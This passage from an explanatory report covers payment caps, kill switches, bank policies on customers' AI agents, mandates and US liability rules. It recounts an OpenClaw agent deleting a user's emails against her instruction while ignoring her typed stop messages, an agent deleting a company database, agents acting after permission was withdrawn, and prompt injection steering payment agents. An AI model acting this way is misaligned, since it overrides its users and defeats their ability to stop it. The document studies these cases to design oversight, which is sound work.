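Chance alone would almost never triple the number of refunds in an hour, but real demand is uneven. If nearly all refunds arrived during 12 hours of the day, those hours would average $1,425 in refunds, and an hour 50% busier than that would exceed the cap. The retailer should base the cap on its own records of busy hours rather than the daily average.

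Some peaks in refunds are predictable. If the retailer recalls a $40 lamp that 500 customers bought, it owes them $20,000. Ordinary refunds leave only $7,900 of the daily cap, so the last customers would wait more than two days. A manager should raise both caps in advance, for those orders only and for a set time.

An attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose to delay everyone else's refunds. The $200 cap per customer makes this harder. About $1,388 of the allowance is unused in an ordinary hour, so the attacker would need seven accounts with refundable orders.

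### Errors that stay below the limits

The retailer loses $171 a day to wrong small refunds, or about $7 an hour. An hourly cap of $2,100 can't stop them, and a cap low enough to do so would also block nearly all correct refunds. Over a year these errors cost about $62,000, more than most bursts of refunds that the cap would contain.

Caps can also miss a larger fault. If a software error sent every small refund to the wrong customer without changing the number or size of refunds, the retailer would lose $17,100 a day and reach neither the hourly nor the daily cap. Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorization as an open problem in agent payments, and limits on totals do not solve it.

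An attacker who knows the caps can stay just below them. With only the hourly cap, the attacker could steal about $33,300 a day on top of ordinary refunds. The daily cap of $25,000 reduces this to $7,900. Adding a monthly cap of $600,000 would reduce the total over 30 days from $237,000 to $87,000.

Some errors make the totals fall. If the code doesn't convert dollars to cents, each customer gets 1% of what the shop owes her, and the total for small refunds drops from about $712 an hour to about $7. An upper limit can't catch this error, so the gateway should also alert someone when the total is unusually low.

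## Kill switches

The retailer's caps limit how much a faulty agent can pay out in an hour, but the fault continues until someone stops the agent. A hard kill switch does this from outside, usually by revoking the agent's credential or making the gateway refuse its requests. It works even if the model ignores every instruction or the agent's software has frozen. Other ways of stopping an agent offer less certainty:

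| Control | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request to stop | Someone sends the agent a message | The model or the agent's software acting on the message |
| Pause | The agent's software holds the next step, and the agent keeps its permissions | The agent's software working properly |
| Circuit breaker | A program stops the agent when a measurement crosses a limit | The right measurement and limit |
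| Hard kill switch | A person or program cuts off the agent's access | The switch covering every route the agent can use |

A circuit breaker is an automatic trigger that can activate either a pause or a kill switch. Once tripped, a circuit breaker for payments should stay tripped until a person resets it, whereas a velocity limit lets refunds through again as soon as there is room under the cap.

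### The OpenClaw emails, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, asked hers to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. On 23 February 2026 she posted that it had started deleting her inbox anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces the text of Yue's screenshots, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to clear out old emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed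 all the processes on the machine. The agent replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent's software condenses earlier parts of a long session to make room. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this process loses detail. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believes her instruction to wait was lost. The agent said it remembered the instruction, but she had just repeated it, so the reply reveals little about the cause.

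Compaction explains why the deletion started, but not why Yue's messages failed to stop it. OpenClaw already had a stop command, which the software recognizes without relying on the model's judgment, but she never sent the word "stop" on its own. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) quotes a reply telling her that the single word would have worked, repeated if several tasks were waiting.

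All these reports rest on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer acknowledges that the event may not be real. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) support part of her account. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases, so at least two of her messages probably did not work as stop commands when she sent them. The notes don't show that any emails disappeared. "Deleted" may overstate the damage, since people can usually recover emails from the trash for a while.

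OpenClaw's help page now lists all three of her phrases, but each works only as a complete message, and "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list. A retailer's kill switch should be a button that staff can reach from a phone, so that they don't have to remember any wording.

### Levels of kill switch

A retailer needs to be able to stop different amounts of activity:

| Level | Example | What continues |
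|---|---|---|
| One task | Stop work on order 1182 | The agent's other cases |
| One agent | Refuse every request from the refund agent | Agents that answer delivery questions |
| One tool | Disable the refund tool for every agent | Order lookups and drafts |
| One credential | Revoke a payment processor key | Anything that uses a different key |
| One payment type | Block bank transfers | Card refunds |
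| All agents | Refuse every agent's requests | Work by staff |

The narrowest switch that covers the fault causes the least disruption. If one customer's message contains a prompt injection, stopping that customer's case may be enough until other customers send the same text. When staff cannot tell where a fault is, they should stop every agent that might be involved and restart the unaffected ones later.

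These levels work only if the systems can distinguish between agents. If five agents and an old accounting script share one key, revoking it stops all six. Each agent therefore needs its own credential, and the gateway should record the agent and case for each request.

### Response time

The time needed to stop a fault is the sum of three parts:

response time = detection + decision + propagation

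Propagation is the time the stop takes to reach every system that must enforce it. Suppose the fault from the discussion of limits starts at 14:00 and issues a $99.99 refund every second. An employee notices at 14:15, a manager decides to stop the agent at 14:19, and the stop takes full effect at 14:20.

| Part | Minutes | Refunds requested | Cost without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 | 900 | $90,000 |
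| Decision | 4 | 240 | $24,000 |
| Propagation | 1 | 60 | $6,000 |
| Total | 20 | 1,200 | $120,000 |

The hourly cap would hold the loss to $2,100. Without a cap, a retailer would save $60,000 by detecting the fault in five minutes, but only $6,000 by using a switch that took effect instantly.

### What to do during a stop

Once the manager decides to stop the agent, staff make the gateway refuse its requests and then revoke its key at the payment processor. Blocking requests at the gateway is quick, and revoking the key also disables any copy the agent may have found elsewhere. Staff need a separate read-only key to check what the agent has done, because the revoked key no longer works.

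The switch also has to freeze the refund queue. If no other refunds had used up the hourly cap, 21 faulty refunds would have gone out and 1,179 would be waiting. The gateway normally releases queued refunds as room appears under the cap, so it would send about 21 more each hour even though the agent had stopped. Staff should not simply delete the queue, because about eight of the refunds requested in those 20 minutes were probably ordinary ones that the retailer owes.

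In-flight payments have already left the gateway. The processor may cancel a few, but the retailer should assume that most will go through. If a request has no recorded result, staff should look it up by its idempotency key before correcting anything.

Staff then copy the logs, the queue and the agent's saved memory before anyone restarts the software or prompts the agent for an explanation. Yue's agent reported that it had already written a new rule into its memory file. The rule may have helped prevent a repeat, but adding it changed a record that an investigator would want to see.

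An employee reconciles the accounts by comparing the gateway's log with the processor's list of refunds and the shop's return cases. The comparison separates correct refunds from wrong ones and identifies those that customers are still waiting for. The retailer can then tell customers what happened and ask for wrong payments back.

The agent should restart only after someone has found the cause and tested the fix. The gateway must also recheck every held refund, because an employee may have paid some by hand while the agent was stopped. The retailer could restart the agent in draft-only mode, then allow refunds under a lower cap for a day. A person should make each change, using permissions the agent does not have.

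### When a kill switch helps

The argument for relying on a kill switch has three premises:

- Someone or something notices the fault in time.
- The switch covers every route by which the agent acts.
- The stopped state is safer than the running one.

A kill switch can't help if the damage is done before anyone can react. PocketOS's founder says the company's agent deleted its database in nine seconds, and no employee could have stepped in that quickly. A kill switch also wouldn't help with the retailer's six wrong refunds a day, because they look like all the others. It is useful for damage that builds up over minutes or hours, provided that someone is watching. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen Drift tokens only after 12 days.

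A kill switch can appear to work while the agent continues through a browser session, a scheduled job or another agent that the switch doesn't cover. An agent can also act on an approval that has since been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents that fixed a bug and then tried to publish the new software to the live system after permission to do so had been withdrawn. The publishing service let through all 12 attempts by three of the models when it checked only the software itself, and blocked all 12 when it also checked for current permission.

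After 11 of 12 such refusals that came without notice, the agents published to a test system instead. They did nothing wrong, because the instructions named this alternative and the agents had separate permission to use it. But a retailer's agent might respond to a disabled refund tool by issuing store credit or ordering a replacement. If the agent is misjudging claims, the kill switch needs to disable those actions too.

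Whether stopping an agent is safer depends on what it is doing at the time. Suppose a customer asks the retailer to close her account and pay out the $60 balance. The agent closes the account, but the kill switch stops it before it sends the money. She can no longer log in, and the retailer still owes her $60.

If an agent has to pay out a customer's balance and close the account, it is better to pay first, because a stop between the two steps would then leave an open account with no balance. When no order is safe at every point, the software should record which steps are complete so that an employee can finish the job. For a bulk update, it should keep a separate record for each customer.

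Stopping the agent also leaves other customers waiting. The retailer receives 25 refund requests an hour, which take 125 minutes of staff time to handle by hand, so keeping up requires just over two employees at a time. Manual handling would cost $1,250 over a full day, compared with $270 for the agent's ordinary mistakes. A kill switch is therefore the wrong response to a steady 1% error rate. If the agent's drafts are still reliable, having staff check and post them would cost only $250 a day.

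An agent may also do work that protects people, such as freezing a stolen card. Stopping the agent could cause harm within minutes, so the company needs trained staff ready to take over before using the switch.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million when its automated trading software malfunctioned and its staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). No AI model was involved, but the software acted faster than staff could understand what it was doing.

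Knight's order router, SMARS, split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the market. Knight was adding code for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an old feature called Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares already bought or sold for a parent order. Power Peg had used that count to determine when to stop, and Knight never retested the old code after the change.

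From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, whether or not the parent order was complete.

Only 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

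Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced that limit, and staff could not quickly tell where the position came from because the account held trades from several sources. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and its reports became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

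Knight's staff therefore seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight already had an automatic stop for some strategies of a single trading group, which shut them down when losses or profits passed set limits. It had no equivalent for the whole firm, and no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, such a comparison would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

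If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. This estimate is rough, because the order doesn't list losses by minute and Knight still had to sell or buy back the unwanted shares after the trading stopped. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

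### Rules for automated trading

That US rule, Rule 15c3-5, mainly requires controls that act before an order reaches the market. A broker must have systems reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or that appear to be errors because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

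The SEC concluded in its order that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that Knight's monitoring tool did not comply with the rule because it could not stop orders. The order does not describe the rule as requiring a kill switch by name.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) explicitly requires a kill function. Under Article 12, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the markets it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

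ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, clarifies that the firm can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button connected to every system, as long as one decision can withdraw all the orders or any part of them at once. A retailer that uses two payment companies could meet the same standard with two switches and one person authorized to order the use of both.

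Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so it could not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades. Other parts of the regulation require firms to have a way to manage outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Firms' monitoring systems must also produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

These trading rules don't apply to the retailer's refunds, but they are useful models. Rule 15c3-5 corresponds to the gateway's caps, and Article 12 corresponds to freezing the queue.

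### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Once that article applies, the people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A payment agent needs this way to stop the AI system itself, and it also needs the kind of stop in Article 12 of the trading regulation, which deals with orders that have already left the firm.

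The retailer's refund agent almost certainly falls outside Article 14. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance, but not ordinary shop refunds. If the retailer also used the agent to judge whether a customer could afford to pay in installments, that use could count as high-risk.

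### Who can stop the agent

Anyone on duty in customer service or finance should be able to stop the refund agent without asking a manager. That could save most of the four minutes spent on the decision. Restarting it should require a named manager, because an unnecessary restart can cost far more than an unnecessary stop.

Someone also has to be available to use the kill switch outside working hours. If a fault starts at 17:00 on Friday and nobody notices until 9:00 on Monday, it runs for 64 hours. In that time the agent could pay out up to $75,000, even with the retailer's cap of $25,000 in any 24 hours. The EU trading regulation requires firms to test how staff reach one another out of hours, and to keep compliance staff in contact at all times with someone who has access to the kill function.

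Automatic triggers can stop an agent when nobody is watching. The retailer normally issues about four small refunds in ten minutes. A circuit breaker in the gateway that trips at 70 requests in ten minutes would stop the example fault within 70 seconds. Without a cap, refunds by then would total at most $7,000. The EU regulation requires a similar control for trading systems, which must shut off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns them back on.

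A comparison like the one Knight lacked could work even faster. The gateway would stop the agent if several refunds had no matching return case, or if one case produced several refunds. But the refund agent can open return cases itself, so a fault might create a false match. The check should use records the agent cannot create, such as the customer's original message or the warehouse's scan of a returned parcel.

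### False alarms and drills

Stopping the agent unnecessarily for an hour would cost the retailer about $52 in staff time if employees handled the 25 refunds by hand. With the hourly cap in place, stopping a real fault might save up to $2,100 in that hour. At those figures, a stop is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 2.5%, so staff should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

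Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore the alarm or raise the threshold until it never trips. If a recall produces a predictable burst of refunds, the manager who raises the refund cap should also adjust the circuit breaker for the same orders and period.

A drill shows whether the switch works and how long it takes. The retailer could send test refunds through every route the agent uses, press the switch and count how many refunds still go through. If the switch took six minutes to take effect everywhere instead of one, the example fault would cost another $30,000 without a cap. The drill should include the queue, scheduled jobs and any helper agents, and end with a practice reconciliation and restart.

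The EU trading regulation requires firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year. They must also run separate stress tests at twice the highest volume of the past six months, without affecting live systems. Testing under heavy traffic matters because Knight's monitoring tool became unreliable just when staff needed it. An agent changes more often than once a year, so the retailer should also repeat the shutdown test whenever it adds a tool or credential.

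### When the control itself fails

Suppose the gateway has to check with a separate server before letting the refund agent act, and that server goes down. If the gateway fails open, refunds continue and nobody can stop them through the switch. If it fails closed, refunds wait until the server returns.

Refunds should fail closed here too, as they do when the gateway cannot reach its running total. Santos-Grueiro's design also refuses an action when evidence of permission is missing, which he acknowledges can block valid work during an outage.

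The best choice can differ within the same agent:

| Action | If the control fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer's own parcel | Continue | A short outage adds little risk |
| Issue a refund | Wait | The retailer may not get the money back |
| Export customer records | Wait | Nobody can recall a leaked file |
| Freeze a card reported stolen | Continue | Waiting gives the thief more time |

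Lookups should still stop if someone suspects that an attacker is using the agent to steal data.

One way to make refunds fail closed is to give the gateway permission that expires after one minute unless it is renewed. Pressing the switch stops the renewals, and so does a crash of the server that issues them. A stop could take up to a minute to take effect. Shorter permissions would stop the agent sooner, but even a brief network fault would then delay refunds.

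The retailer needs a second switch in case the gateway is frozen or compromised. Trading firms have one outside their own systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to do so. For the retailer, the nearest equivalent is revoking the agent's key on the payment processor's website. At least two employees should be able to do that, with logins that do not depend on the gateway.

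## Agents that customers bring to their own bank accounts

Unlike the retailer with its refund agent, a bank does not choose the agent that a customer brings to her own account, hold its key or have the power to switch it off. Meta launched one of these agents, Muse, in September 2026. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, Muse can browse, fill out forms, negotiate and make purchases for its user. It can also log in to her bank if she gives it her banking username and password.

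The bank can't inspect the agent's instructions or test the agent before it handles money. If the agent uses the customer's password, the bank's systems treat the login as hers. National Law Review (2026) points out that the agent then has all her permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. An agent that she asked only to check her balance could therefore also send a transfer.

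Banks already offer narrower access to human helpers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets an account owner appoint one person who may only view the account and another who may also make certain transactions. Each has a separate username and password, so the bank can tell them from the owner and end one person's access without affecting anyone else's. These controls don't work for an agent that logs in with the owner's password, because its login details are the same as the owner's.

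### The restrictions of October and November 2026

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. Other large institutions described their own policies within days. The table draws mainly on National Law Review. The Bank of America entry comes from The Paypers (2026), and PNC's date comes from WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026).

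| Institution | Date | Policy on outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced 13 October | They may not log in with a customer's credentials | Read-only data through connectors such as Plaid |
| Bank of America | Announced 14 October | Limited access to deposits; a person should approve money leaving an account | Read-only data through authorized connectors |
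| Charles Schwab | Announced 16 October | It blocks unauthorized agents | Read-only connections for agents, still in development |
| Citigroup | Announced 16 October | They may not log in or make transactions on its platforms | Limited read-only data through certain providers |
| Wells Fargo | In force 24 November | Customers use them at their own risk, and the bank may block them | Use of agents, unless the bank blocks them |
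| PNC | In force from 19 December | They may not make transactions | Transactions that PNC specifically permits |

Some of these announcements described existing practice. A JPMorgan spokeswoman confirmed on 13 October that the bank already blocked outside agents, and Schwab was already turning them away. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), dated 18 March, already treats an agent's actions as the customer's own if the customer has given the agent access. A revised agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

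In addition to its ban, Citigroup has updated its user agreement to make customers responsible for what their agents do, a bank spokesperson said in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citizens and Ally have given similar warnings, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

### How the measures differ

A bank can block only the agents it recognizes. Banks typically spot and stop transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, an industry source told Reuters, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm stops 10 to 20 attempts a week, but that figure excludes any it missed.

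Identification helps a bank apply different rules to agents, but a fraudster can omit it. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes Chase's website terms, which require permitted agents to label all their traffic and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol for telling companies that an agent is acting for a customer.

A read-only connection keeps the customer's password away from the agent. With Plaid, for example, the connector holds her credentials and passes on data such as her balance, as The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) explains. The agent can't send money or pay a bill through the connection. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol for its own connections. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Schwab's permissions,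 not the protocol, would prevent transactions.

This kind of connection suits a customer who wants to know where her money went last month. It still gives the agent a detailed record of her life, and Chase warns in its agreement that its privacy policies don't apply to the agent.

**Human approval** lets an agent prepare a payment while the customer decides whether to send it. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank was working with AI providers so that a person authorizes money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank has not said how the approval would work. The request would have to reach the customer through something the agent can't control, such as the banking app on her phone.

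PYMNTS reports survey evidence that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. A customer approving household payments has more reason to read each request than someone approving a shop's refunds, because there are far fewer requests and the money is her own. Even so, people in Yan's experiment approved many actions they had never asked for.

**Terms that put the risk on the customer** are meant to determine who bears any loss after a payment, and don't stop the payment itself. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The more detailed Chase agreement makes the customer responsible if her agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds the authority she gave it, and frees the bank from any duty to investigate whether the agent's instructions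 are valid.

A bank can combine these measures. If a customer's agent gets past JPMorgan's block, the bank's terms still treat the agent's payments as the customer's own.

### The banks' security argument

The banks' strongest argument is that sharing login details with an agent would weaken security even if no agent had yet misbehaved. Banks often ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. If she gives that code to her agent, the code no longer shows that she is present. The agent's provider may also store her password, giving thieves another place to steal it.

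Prompt injection is more dangerous here than in the retailer's refund agent, which can send money only to the original payment method. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay the bills in her inbox. A fraudster emails a fake electricity bill with his own account number, and the agent pays it from her checking account. The bank sees the right password and an ordinary amount, so it may not flag the payment. If the payment is instant, she probably won't get the money back unless the fraudster agrees to return it.

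The evidence is thin, but it supports the claim that agents are already using customers' bank accounts. It gives little indication of how often they make unwanted payments. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 22 October that banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, that some had contacted call centers, and that some appeared to act beyond their instructions. Gulf News notes that no confirmed reports show customers losing money from this activity, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank, which also blocks agents, had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. In many of the reported cases, customers had given the agents their passwords.

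David Sacks, a technology investor, argues that most of this activity is customers sharing credentials so that agents can act for them, which may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his proposal that banks should support agents directed by their users. He cites American Express's authorized connection in Muse, which lets customers grant, limit and revoke access. Sacks accepts read-only access as a sensible interim step and urges caution about giving agents full access through a customer's password. His disagreement with the banks is therefore more about how soon they should offer an alternative than about password sharing itself.

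### The deposits at stake

Critics also suspect the banks of protecting cheap deposits. The average US checking account pays about 0.1% interest. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move households' idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $5,000, a customer would earn $165 to $250 a year instead of $5.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to The Paypers, paying 3% on those balances would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. That is an upper bound for a 3% rate, because it assumes that every dollar starts earning interest. Many customers would leave some money in checking to pay bills, even if they had capable agents. If a tenth of the money started earning interest, the cost would be about $4.7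 billion a year.

Depositors would gain most of what the banks lost. Slok's wider concern is that losing these cheap deposits, which banks use to fund loans, could affect borrowers too.

JPMorgan's plans strengthen the suspicion. It has begun a pilot of Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves their money to earn more. The bank therefore accepts that software can usefully do this job, at least when the bank controls the software. That control lets JPMorgan test Smart Cash, limit it and switch it off, but also choose which accounts the money can go to.

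Deposits don't explain every restriction, though. Amazon has blocked Muse, and Delta and Yelp have also shut out agents, although none of the three depends on checking accounts for funding. They may have other commercial reasons to want customers to use their sites directly. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to The Paypers.

Once banks have secure connections for agents, the transfers they allow will be a good test of their motives. Moving $2,000 to a savings account in the customer's own name at another bank is less open to fraud than paying a stranger, although thieves do open accounts in other people's names. Such transfers also cost the customer's bank the most in lost deposits. A bank that let approved agents pay strangers but not move money to the customer's own account elsewhere would have trouble defending its policy on security grounds.

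Such transfers can still hurt the customer. If the agent leaves too little in checking and her rent payment fails, an assumed $35 fee would cancel about 11 weeks of the extra interest at 3.3%. A minimum balance set at the bank would prevent this mistake whichever agent she used.

Federal rules may decide how much choice banks have. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requiring banks to share customers' data with authorized third parties, free of charge, through software interfaces. National Law Review reports that a federal court blocked the rule's enforcement and that the CFPB sent a proposed revision for White House review in August 2026. Open questions include whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's authorized representative. The rule covers access to data, so even a version that favors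 agents might not let them move money.

### A purchase with Stripe's Link wallet

Instead of sharing a password, a customer can give the agent limited authority that a payment system can check. This fits the advice in Davidovic and Tourpe's note for the International Monetary Fund to leave payment to fixed rules.

Stripe's Link wallet for agents works this way. Suppose the retailer's customer asks her agent to buy another $40 lamp:

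1. The agent finds the lamp and sends Link a request to spend $40 at the retailer.
2. Link asks the customer to approve the purchase.
3. If she agrees, Link gives the agent a one-time card or a payment token, which is a code that stands in for her payment details.
4. The agent uses it to pay the retailer.

The agent never needs the customer's bank password or ordinary card number. If someone steals the one-time card number after the purchase, they can't use it again. If the customer refuses the request, the agent has nothing to pay with.

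Her approval covers only the payment, so she still has to check what the agent is buying. A $40 charge at the right shop looks correct even if the agent has put the wrong lamp in the basket. She must also be available to approve the purchase. If the lamp is scarce and comes back into stock at 3 a.m., it may sell out before she wakes up.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A mandate is a checkable record of what a customer has authorized an agent in advance to buy or pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines a common format for mandates so that different agents, shops and payment companies can read them.

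In AP2, the customer's device digitally signs the mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes "$50" to "$500", the signature no longer matches.

Google's first version, published in September 2025, has three kinds of mandate. A cart mandate records the exact items and price that the customer approves when she is present. An intent mandate sets the conditions under which the agent may buy when she is absent. A payment mandate shows the card network and the card issuer that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

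A customer who wants a lamp that is out of stock might sign an intent mandate for "one white desk lamp, at most $50, before Friday". If the retailer offers one for $48 at 3 a.m. on Thursday, the agent accepts, and the retailer's software can check the offer against the customer's conditions before taking the payment. The software should refuse a $60 lamp or a purchase on Saturday.

The customer might not want the lamp even though the purchase meets every condition she signed. It may need a bulb that she can't buy locally, or another shop may have the same lamp for $35. An attacker may also have led the agent to choose the lamp by hiding text in a product page.

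| Question | Can a valid mandate answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the customer's key sign these conditions? | Yes |
| Has anyone changed them since? | Yes |
| Is the price within the limit? | Yes |
| Has the agent already used this mandate? | Only if a system records each use |
| Did she understand the conditions? | No |
| Is this the lamp she wanted? | Only as far as the conditions describe it |
| Did the lamp arrive in good condition? | No |

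More detailed conditions leave less room for unwanted purchases, but they take longer to write. A customer who has to specify a lamp's bulb, height, brand and finish may save little effort by having an agent buy it. A low spending limit is often more practical because it caps the loss. It works only if the payment system counts mandates as well as checking each one, since ten $50 mandates would let the agent spend $500.

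If an agent buys a $48 lamp that the customer doesn't want, a return policy helps more than a better signature would, because the customer can send the lamp back for a refund. Bank transfers have no equivalent, so a bank that accepted mandates would need stricter mandates. For example, the bank could enforce "at most $500 a month, only to my own savings account, and never leaving less than $1,000 in checking" without understanding how the agent reasons.

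A signed mandate can also serve as evidence for either side in a dispute. If the agent spent $60 on a $50 mandate, the customer can prove that it exceeded her limit. If it spent $48 on a lamp she dislikes, the shop can prove that she authorized a purchase of that kind.

### Who bears the loss under US law

Regulation E, the main federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, covers most debit card payments and online transfers but generally not wires. It limits how much a customer can lose to an unauthorized transfer, which it defines as one that someone else initiates without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the customer.

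The limit depends mainly on how quickly she reports the problem. If a thief steals her login details and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she can lose at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, she may bear all later losses that a prompt report would have prevented.

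If a customer gives someone her password or other means of access, Regulation E does not treat that person's transfers as unauthorized unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the authority she gave, using a family member or co-worker as its example. If a customer gives her brother her password to pay a $40 bill and he sends himself $400, she is liable for the $400.

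Regulation E was not written with AI agents in mind. It defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A court might regard the company that runs the agent as the person the customer gave access to, or treat the agent as a tool the customer used to make the transfer herself. Under either reading, the customer would probably bear the loss if the agent made a mistake that didn't involve fraud.

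| What happens | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| Her agent pays $400 instead of $40 | She bears the loss |
| The agent pays again after she has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | The bank bears the loss |
| A thief steals her password from the agent's provider | The bank bears most of the loss if she reports it promptly |
| A fraudster tricks her into giving her password to a fake agent | The bank bears most of the loss if she reports it promptly |
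| A hidden instruction makes her real agent pay a fraudster | Unsettled |

The last case is the hardest. The customer can argue that the fraudster initiated the transfer and that she never gave him access, but the bank can reply that the agent initiated it with the password she gave it. Which argument prevails could decide who pays for the most worrying kind of attack on these agents.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, doesn't let a bank's terms waive the rights it gives consumers. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized. Carelessness doesn't raise the customer's liability limit, so a bank can't charge her more than $50 for a promptly reported theft just because she wrote her password down.

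The new terms therefore matter less than some headlines suggest. When an agent oversteps its instructions, they mostly repeat what Regulation E already implies, and a court should not enforce any that go further. The Chase agreement, for example, has the customer assume "the entire risk" of fraudulent use of her login details, but that clause can't override the $50 and $500 limits on liability for a consumer whose password was stolen. The agreement also states that its limits on liability apply only as far as the law permits. The terms may still discourage customers from making claims that they would win.

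A customer who stops trusting an agent should notify the bank at once and keep a record of the notice, because it ends the agent's authority under Regulation E. She should also change her password and end any open sessions. National Law Review advises banks to train staff to record the agent's name when a customer gives notice, and to be able to reset her login details on request.

Paying by credit card gives the customer more protection. Federal law caps her liability for unauthorized use at $50, and she can often dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. The agent's provider may also cover some losses. Cybernews reports that Muse comes with free coverage of up to $1,000 per claim for problems such as damage, loss and price drops. That would cover a purchase such as a lamp, but probably only a small part of the loss if an agent emptied a savings account.

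Regulation E protects only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the retailer gave an outside agent the password to its business account, the $50 limit on liability would not apply, and the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the bank and on state commercial law.

In June 2026, before the banks announced their October restrictions, Representative Bill Foster asked whether the country had legal certainty about what happens "when a payment goes off the rails" because of an agent. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records the exchange. Bank of America is still working out with agent providers who should be liable, and officials told the Financial Times that the law on how customers authorize agents may need clarification.
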